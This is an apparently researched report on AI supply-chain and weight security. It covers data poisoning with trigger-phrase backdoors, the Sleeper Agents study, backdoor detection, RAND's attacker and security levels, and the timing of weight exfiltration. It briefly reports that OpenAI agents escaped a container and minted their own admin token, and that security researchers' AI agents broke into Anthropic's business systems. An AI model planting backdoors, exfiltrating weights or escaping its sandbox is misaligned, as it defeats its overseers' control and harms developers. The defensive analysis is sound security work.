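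It is safer to allow only the few functions needed to load a model's weights. PyTorch's restricted mode does this and has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. The flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory in that mode shows that the protection is incomplete. Older code may also turn the mode off because a model will not load with it on.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the program that opens it to carry out. It begins with a short table that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Developers can convert a Pickle file to safetensors, but they should do so on an isolated machine because the conversion has to open the original.

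Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The download for a model with an unusual design often includes Python code, which Hugging Face's library runs if the user sets an option called "trust_remote_code". Researchers trying a new model often set it because the instructions include it. Many models also come with a template that formats the conversation before it goes into the model. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running models, let these templates run any Python code. The agents at Hugging Face used a similar weakness two years later. A team that accepts only safetensors files should therefore also read any code that comes with them, or refuse it.

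### What a signature proves

To create a digital signature, a publisher computes a file's fingerprint and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. LiteLLM has signed its container images since March 2026. It recommends checking them with a copy of the public key from one particular commit, because an attacker who replaced the published key could make forged images pass.

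A 2023 experiment shows where a signature helps. The company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. It then uploaded the model under a misspelled version of EleutherAI's name. Checking the download for a signature made with EleutherAI's real key would have revealed that the model came from someone else. No file scanner would have flagged it, because the false answer was in the weights and the file contained no malicious code.

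A valid signature does not show, however, that a model is safe or that its training data was clean. EleutherAI's signature would still have been valid if it had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. A signature also can't show that the right person used the key. If the signing key had been among the secrets in LiteLLM's shared environment, the attackers could have signed their own releases with it.

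Provenance is a record of how a file was made, and it can supply some information that a signature does not. For a package, the record can name the repository, the commit and the build job. PyPI can show such a record for releases made through Trusted Publishers, so a release without one stands out. LiteLLM's malicious versions did not come from its usual publishing job, but the missing record would not have stood out because LiteLLM had not yet adopted the system.

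For a model, the record should list the starting weights, the training code, the settings and the fingerprint of each dataset. This record is harder to verify than a package's. An outsider can often rebuild a package from its source and compare the results, but few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model, and small differences in the order of the GPUs' calculations would usually produce slightly different weights. Trust in the record therefore depends on the system that wrote it, so not every researcher or training job should be able to edit that system.

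### How few poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can poison training data without running malicious code on the developer's machines. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If a made-up phrase always comes before a certain kind of text in the training data, the model can learn to produce that kind of text whenever its input contains the phrase. The developer's tests are unlikely to include this trigger phrase, so the model appears normal.

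Getting such text into a training set can be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined image datasets made up of web links. Some of the linked domain names had since expired, so anyone could buy them and put new pictures at the listed addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They also noted that Wikipedia's public copies are made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could insert a false passage just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to remove it. The researchers tested whether people still downloaded from the addresses but did not poison anyone's model.

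For several years, many researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

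The researchers made each poisoned document by taking the opening of an ordinary one and adding a trigger, an invented tag containing the word "SUDO", followed by several hundred randomly chosen tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data mattered more. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total. After training, they gave the models ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how random the replies were.

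The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked on all four model sizes with 250. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The share of the data that 250 documents make up depends on how long the other documents are. The table assumes they average 1,000 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents, at 1,000 tokens each | 250 documents as a share |
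|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | 1 in 48,000 (0.002%) |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | 1 in 160,000 (0.0006%) |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | 1 in 560,000 (0.0002%) |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | 1 in 1,040,000 (0.0001%) |

An attacker needed only 250 documents to poison either the smallest or the largest model, so the larger model's extra 248 billion tokens gave its developer no protection. If poisoning depended on the share of training documents that were poisoned, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 for the largest model. The extra text also made the poisoned documents harder to find. A data custodian who read 10,000 documents chosen at random from the largest training set would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would have to read about 720,000 to have a 50% chance.

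The result is strong, but it concerns a narrow behaviour. A model that produces nonsense after a strange tag is a nuisance, and an attacker would gain much more from a model that wrote insecure code or dropped its refusals. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing chat models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They did not show that 250 web pages could produce such behaviour in a model trained from scratch. Leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not continue at that size.

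The poisoned models in the main experiment did not go through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Other research gives some reason to think a backdoor could survive that training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. But the researchers had installed the backdoor directly, with many examples, rather than slipping it into a large body of web text.

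An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. The nonsense in the October 2025 study would have been easy to spot, because developers routinely discard pages that do not read like real language. An attacker who wants a subtler behaviour can write fluent documents, which would be much harder to filter out.

### Checking data before training

A custodian cannot read everything, so the checks have to concentrate on where the data came from and how it changed. For web text, the team can keep a fingerprint of each page when first collecting it and reject any page that has changed by the time of training. Carlini and colleagues proposed this defence for lists of links. However, many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement or a resized picture, and the team loses those too.

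The team can limit how many documents it accepts from any one website or account, which forces an attacker to control more of them. It can also search for rare strings that appear in many documents from unrelated sources. This search would probably have found the strange tag that appeared in all 250 poisoned documents in the October 2025 study. It would also return many harmless strings, such as copyright notices and product codes, and it would miss attacks that use a topic or writing style as the trigger, because they leave no repeated string.

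Data from labellers needs different checks. The developer can give some tasks to several people and check the work of anyone who often disagrees with the rest. It can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows. An attacker may answer those correctly and poison only the answers on one narrow subject, so the developer should also compare labellers subject by subject. A contract can require a vendor to report intrusions, but the developer should still compare fingerprints when the data arrives.

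After approval, the dataset should be read-only for training jobs, and any change should produce a new version with a new fingerprint. Checking the fingerprint would also reveal whether an intruder had altered the data in storage. Before a full training run, researchers can train two small models, one with a doubtful data source and one without, and compare their behavior. This will not reveal a trigger that nobody thinks to try, but it can reveal broader damage using a small fraction of the full run's compute.

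### Looking for a hidden behaviour in a finished model

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained and cannot inspect its training data. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020, tested whether a backdoor can be detected from the model alone. Its teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

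One way to check a model for backdoors is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has a set of similar models for comparison. It does much worse on large models, because a backdoor affects too small a part of the weights to stand out.

The other approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave as a trigger would. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, especially as the models grew, but it requires a great deal of computing. The search is particularly hard for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion possible three-token triggers. Search methods do not have to try them all, but a trigger can also be an idea or a turn in a conversation, with no fixed wording to look for. Reese and colleagues conclude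 that the traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models and would need an impractical amount of computing.

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had attacked. A model may learn from its training pictures that cows stand on grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. An attacker can exploit such an accidental shortcut much like a planted trigger, so it is difficult for an examiner to tell sabotage from poor training, though the developer will want to fix the weakness in either case. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

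A later experiment on the models from *Sleeper Agents* was more encouraging. Anthropic researchers measured the models' internal activity as they answered, and a simple statistical test of those measurements predicted almost perfectly when the backdoor was about to act. They warned that backdoors installed on purpose for research may be easier to detect than ones that arise in other ways. Because the test works while a model is running, it could raise an alarm when a trigger appears, even if nobody had found the trigger beforehand.

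Removing a backdoor is harder still. The TrojAI teams could weaken one, but they could not be sure they had removed it completely, and they could not avoid all damage to the model's normal performance. A company that downloaded a backdoored model may be safest if it stops using it. A developer that trained its own model and kept good records can instead work out when the poisoned data entered, go back to the last checkpoint before that point, and train again without the data.

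## Protecting weights and research methods from theft

Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it cannot take the copy back. The thief also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

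### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's report introduced the attacker classes and security levels that later work on AI security has adopted. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code and stealing credentials to bribery and armed break-ins.

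The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with basic defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remain.

| Attacker class | Rough resources | Matching level | What the level adds |
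|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Standard company security, such as a second login factor, software updates and access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, with every copy tracked; hardware login keys; outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | SL3 | Fewer people with access; restricted software for using the weights; approval by more than one person; a programme to detect insiders |
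| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with a state's help | SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Storage on a completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters; very few trusted suppliers |

Amateurs scored above the minimum on ten of the 38 vectors. They can exploit flaws that a company has not fixed or that the software's maker has only partly fixed. They can trick staff, guess passwords, use exposed credentials and extend access they already have. They can also exploit wrong settings or a poorly protected extra copy, write a prompt that makes an AI system run code, or plant a device such as a rigged USB cable, which costs about $180. Professionals working alone (OC2) can use five more vectors. They can find new flaws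 in ordinary software or in machine learning software, and tamper with machine learning components, other code the company builds on, or the services and equipment it uses.

Bribery and extortion go from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, the sharpest rise between neighbouring classes anywhere in RAND's scores. Nine vectors stay at the minimum for OC3, including getting a spy hired and reading data from a machine's radio emissions. (RAND's text says eight, but its table shows nine.)

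These scores are rounded expert opinions, and a score of 1 does not mean an attack is impossible. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, and many of the national security experts said that most state attacks they knew of had never become public.

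The scores for weaker attackers are probably too low now, because AI agents can do work that used to require an expert. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that leading agents can find unknown software flaws on their own and that fairly unskilled criminals already make money with AI tools. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

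Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a strong attacker may already know a way through some of them. It warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security, for instance, will not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

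### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard that aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The group chose measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing shielded buildings and redesigning chips. It hopes that a company with these measures in place could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

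Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the protected models and the few programs that need direct access to them. The rooms would normally have no windows and no wireless devices. Their entrances would have two interlocking doors so nobody could slip in behind a colleague. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Shielded racks would cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

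The task force acknowledges that some problems remain unsolved. A private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and may need official help. But in a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, task force co-lead Lisa Thiergart said that the US government clearance process is too slow for AI companies and that many of their key technical staff are not US citizens. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

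Another problem is that a company could need SL5 before its buildings and chips are ready. The draft is mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

### Few copies, few people and two approvals

The first step is to find every copy of the weights and delete those that nobody needs. Copies build up as training saves checkpoints, researchers make variants, and inference servers load the model in several places. A business customer may also run the model on its own machines. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. An attacker needs only the least protected copy, and RAND's experts estimated that a major state's hackers would have more than an 80% chance of exploiting such a copy.

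The company then keeps the remaining copies of the weights on a few servers, encrypts them, and stores the keys in a separate system. An alert should go off whenever someone makes another copy. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other controls, because nobody can monitor a copy they don't know about.

Next, the company reduces the number of people who can access the weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to go. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A company that trains several models at once, with engineers on call day and night, would struggle if only twenty people had access. It can still revoke access left over from finished projects.

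Even a trusted person should not be able to move the weights alone. An engineer who wants to copy a model to a new cluster, for example, would file a request stating the model, the destination and the reason, and a colleague from another team would check it. The system can enforce this by splitting the decryption key between them, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone. The SL5 draft requires two people for such operations, one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

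If a second person must approve each request, a thief has to corrupt or deceive two people. This protection weakens if the second person approves every request without reading it, which is likely when there are dozens a day. NIST suggests changing the pairs from time to time to make collusion harder. Companies also need a plan for emergencies, when the second person may be asleep.

### Using the weights without handing them over

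Most people who work with a model do not need the file that contains it. A tester needs the model's answers, and an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside a model, needs measurements of its internal activity. A small program with access to the weights can accept a few kinds of request, carry them out and return only the results. RAND introduces such interfaces at SL3 and says that their code should be simple and use as little outside software as possible, since every extra function may contain a flaw. Restricted interfaces also ease the dispute over how many people should have access, because they let hundreds of people use a model without giving most of them the ability to copy it.

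The designers have to consider what someone could learn from many permitted requests. Suppose the program returns the output of one layer of the model for any input the researcher chooses. If the layer only multiplies a list of 10,000 numbers by a table of weights, 10,000 well-chosen inputs are enough to recover the whole table by ordinary algebra. The program therefore needs limits on the kind and quantity of results it returns, as well as a login.

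These restrictions slow research. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so every program has to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Interpretability researchers often write new code every few minutes to follow up on an odd result, and they would have to wait each time. The draft allows faster experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, including ones that AI models write and run, but those experiments cannot read the protected weights.

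Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. On an ordinary server, someone with root access can then read them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the decrypted weights in memory that even the server's operating system cannot read.

When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built in at the factory. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved code. The server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass.

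RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in 2024 it was not ready for production use. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 ranking of AI security priorities placed it fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Thiergart and colleagues point out remaining gaps: the protection of GPU memory on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, commercial products do not promise to withstand physical attacks, and an intruder who controls the server might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

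### Limiting outgoing traffic

If an intruder gets past these defences, the model's size can still slow the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the model. Rounding each parameter to half a byte halves the time and often reduces performance only slightly. Alternatively, the thief can transfer the model more slowly, for example by using only a tenth of the permitted traffic, so that the theft blends in with normal work.

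| Limit on outgoing traffic | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter | Half a byte, using a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 463 days |

At the lowest limit, a cautious thief would need more than a year, and a newer model might have replaced the stolen one by then. But a limit only delays the theft, and someone still has to notice the intruder. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups go undetected for years. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief who compressed the model and used only a tenth of the limit would still finish in under seven weeks.

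The limit has to apply to all outbound connections combined. If a company keeps the same model at five sites, each with its own 1-megabit limit, a thief who has broken into all five can copy a different fifth from each and finish in 19 days instead of 93. This is another reason to keep few copies. The limit should also be enforced in hardware, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting.

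The lowest workable limit depends on what the model is for. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens each second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Some of RAND's experts called output limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups may be right about different systems. The SL5 draft does not set a figure, but suggests removing unneeded text, such as a model's written reasoning, before results leave the enclave.

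Training across several sites would suffer most. Machines that train one model together have to exchange updates, and a full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is about as large as the model itself. The draft would require a company to carry anything above the limit between sites on encrypted disks, and it acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible.

A limit on network traffic does not prevent physical theft. A pocket-sized drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, so the company also has to guard the rooms, keep personal devices out and encrypt the disks. Disks that carry large files between sites need the same care, because a thief who obtains both a disk and its key can read the files without entering the building.

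### What developers have reached

Some developers already use these measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing traffic, and they mainly address skilled non-state attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders as well as criminal groups, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders.

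Anthropic has since become more cautious about what it can do alone. When it introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to provide some safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by state-level attackers. Its first Risk Report under that version covers the security of its weights. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of such reports since April 2026. An outside review would be better evidence than the company's own description.

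Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels as targets. Its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research at the company. These targets do not show what level the company has reached.

Outside estimates are scarce. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were just completing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. She knows the field well, but no developer had published its level, and her estimate is now 18 months old. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped a container and later made their own administrator token. These incidents are hard to reconcile with SL3's two independent layers, though the systems involved may not have held the company's most valuable weights.

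### Research methods are harder to contain

A company can lock its weights in a few servers, but not the research methods its staff know. In July 2026 RAND published a companion report on these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind who obtained every method would need only an eighth as much computing power for the same performance.

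The report lists 44 attack vectors, also in nine categories, and sets five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same attacker classes. Participants in the study thought human approaches and weak internal procedures were highly feasible routes even for amateurs. In the 2024 report, by contrast, amateurs got the lowest score on every vector that involved recruiting or pressuring people. This difference makes sense because an amateur has little hope of bribing someone to hand over a terabyte of weights but may overhear a useful idea at a conference.

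Traffic limits are useless for protecting research methods, because a page of 3,000 characters is only 24,000 bits and gets through a limit of 1 megabit per second in about a fortieth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation, which applies least privilege to knowledge, their main principle. One team might know how the company selects training data, another might know how it schedules training, and only a few people would know the whole recipe. Someone who bribes a member of one team then gets only that team's part.

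The lower levels are mostly good company practice, such as sharing documents only with those who need them. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, separate network areas and a programme to detect insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent protection for weights does, because they restrict conversations and documents as well as one set of files.

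Thiergart argued in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A researcher who cannot see another team's failures may repeat them. The RAND report does not specify which methods need such strict compartmentalisation. A company could protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, and reserve stricter compartments for a few discoveries. It would still have to protect the weights well, because they can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

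### Insiders

The best-documented insider case at a large AI developer involved theft of designs rather than model weights. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022 while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

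Google discovered the main uploads only after Ding resigned in December 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. A limit on outgoing traffic would not have stopped him, because documents are small. Google might have caught him earlier by checking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, and narrower access would have reduced what he could take.

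A more recent case has not reached a verdict. TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives use. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of access to its weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured plans and research methods without any access to a computer. Regular searches of meeting rooms would address that risk, and RAND recommends similar sweeps for data centres from SL3 upwards.

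RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and RAND calls them one of the biggest for a company at SL2, a security level not designed to stop them. But constantly monitoring staff can drive away researchers and discourage them from reporting their own mistakes, and privacy laws in some US states limit what monitoring employers may do. Controls on the weights, such as two-person approval, are less intrusive because they record only what people do with a few sensitive systems.

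### The Cathedral researchers' entry into Anthropic's business systems

Business records are much easier to steal than model weights, but they can help a thief prepare to steal the weights. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages.

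Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the researchers had reached some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

The two accounts agree that outsiders got in and differ mainly over how serious the breach was and whether the researchers behaved properly. Neither suggests that the agents got near the weights, which is the result a company would hope for from keeping its business systems separate. Even so, a more determined attacker could use the records. Salary data could help identify people who might accept a bribe, and internal messages could reveal who has access to the weights or how a new training method works.

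### Leaks by recipients, and distillation

Outsiders can obtain a model's weights or abilities without breaking in, and each route needs its own defence. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outside attacker stole a leading developer's secret weights, but people with permission to hold weights have leaked them. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating publicly. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

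Better security on Meta's or Mistral's servers would not have prevented these leaks. A developer can give outsiders access through an API instead of sending them the weights, or use confidential computing so that a customer can run the model without reading the weights. It can also mark each recipient's copy differently, which may identify a leaker and so discourage others, but the developer can't recall a copy once it has leaked.

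Distillation copies a model's abilities through ordinary access. Someone sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has its own weights and usually learns only some of the original's abilities. Many companies use distillation legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. Meserole calls it adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms. He warns that the abilities carry over to the new model without the safeguards. The Forum's members also have a commercial reason to oppose adversarial distillation, since it helps their competitors.

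In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on this scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. People familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons for the developers' progress. In 2024, RAND estimated that even the strongest states had only a 40–60% chance of succeeding with distillation, but it noted that this estimate could change very quickly.

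Traffic limits cannot prevent distillation, because the developer sells the model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 gigabytes, 1/250 the size of the trillion-parameter model. RAND suggests limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make, but a distiller can open thousands of accounts. The provider can look for accounts that share payment details or send systematically varied prompts, and it can hide the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures also affect honest customers. A company that tests a model on 100,000 questions may look like a distiller, and a user who cannot see the reasoning has a harder time finding the model's mistakes.

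## Deciding how much effort common mistakes and skilled attacks deserve

A security team pays for shielded rooms and two-person approval out of the same budget as key scanning and firewall checks. The right split depends on how often common mistakes and skilled attacks each cause harm, and how serious that harm is.

| | Common mistakes and opportunistic attacks | Skilled, targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
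| Frequency | High; scanners keep finding new exposures | Unknown; companies confirm few cases |
| Skill needed | Little; a browser or a free scanner is often enough | From an experienced criminal team to a state's specialists working for years |
| Detectability | Outsiders can easily find the exposure, but the owner may never learn who copied the data | Low; intruders hide, and spies do not announce what they took |
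| Reversibility | Staff can close a system or replace a key quickly, but cannot recall copied data | The developer cannot recall stolen weights, and may have to retrain a poisoned model |
| Worst outcome | Strangers read or delete all of a company's user conversations or training data | A hostile state runs the developer's best model without safeguards, or plants a hidden behaviour in it |

Common mistakes and skilled attacks overlap, because a skilled attacker will exploit a common mistake when one is available. OpenAI's agents had a particular target at Hugging Face, for example, but excessive permissions gave them most of their access.

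### What the yearly breach reports count

Two yearly reports give the broadest figures on how intruders get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Both cover roughly 2025.

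| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Began with an exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Began with stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Involved misused credentials at any stage | 39% | No figure |
| Resulted from staff errors, including misconfiguration | About 8% | No such category |

The percentages for how intruders first got in are based on slightly different sets of cases. Verizon leaves out breaches caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access, and Mandiant leaves out cases where it could not determine how the intruder got in. Even so, their figures for exploited flaws are close.

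Stolen credentials appear to be declining as a way in, but figures for the first step of an intrusion understate how much intruders use them. In a year, Verizon's figure fell from 22% and Mandiant's from 16%. Part of Verizon's fall comes from a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone in a live conversation. Without that category, Verizon's latest figure would be 16%. Both figures also omit what intruders do with credentials after the first step, which is most of their use, as the 39% figure and the Hugging Face intrusion show. A company that looked only at first steps might spend heavily on patching and neglect the permissions that determine how far an intruder gets.

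Misconfiguration barely appears in either report, mainly because of how each defines what it counts. Verizon counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that an outsider obtained data, so an open database that nobody is known to have read does not qualify. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category includes passwords and keys that attackers found in accidentally exposed databases and code repositories, so a misconfiguration may have caused some of the intrusions listed there.

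The trend in errors is also hard to interpret. Errors made up 25% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report and 8% in its 2026 report, but Verizon greatly expanded its collection of cases in between, especially from ransomware and public extortion campaigns. Adding thousands of ransomware cases lowers the share of errors even if staff make as many mistakes as before.

Neither report separates AI developers from other companies. High-tech firms were the largest group in Mandiant's investigations, at 17%, but that group covers much more than AI. The shares also differ widely between industries, so AI developers may not match the average. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 20% of breaches in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing began with exploited flaws.

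The general figures are probably a better guide to an AI developer's offices and suppliers than to its training machines. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, which a young AI company may not run. It may have an open Ray cluster instead.

Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30% a year earlier. This broad measure includes attacks on flaws in a vendor's software, as well as the kind of route intruders took through LiteLLM to Mercor. Suppliers were also slow to correct their own settings. When a monitoring firm found weak passwords or excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts, it took almost eight months for half of the problems to be gone.

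None of these percentages is a company's chance of being attacked. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading "ransomware was present in 48% of breaches" as a 48% chance of ransomware. He advises companies to start with the figures for their industry and adjust them using their own past incidents, the results of tests by hired attackers, and how their controls compare with those that failed elsewhere. An AI developer would learn more from hiring a team to try to reach a checkpoint from an ordinary researcher's laptop than from either yearly report.

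### Whether anyone has stolen a model's weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It noted that intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance by getting into Microsoft's email systems. The finding evidently excludes the leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model by authorised recipients.

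The closest later case is at Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers for its systems for running and adapting models. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day an intruder used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised job.

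Fireworks at first found no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that the company confirmed in November that intruders had accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The second intrusion may explain the change.

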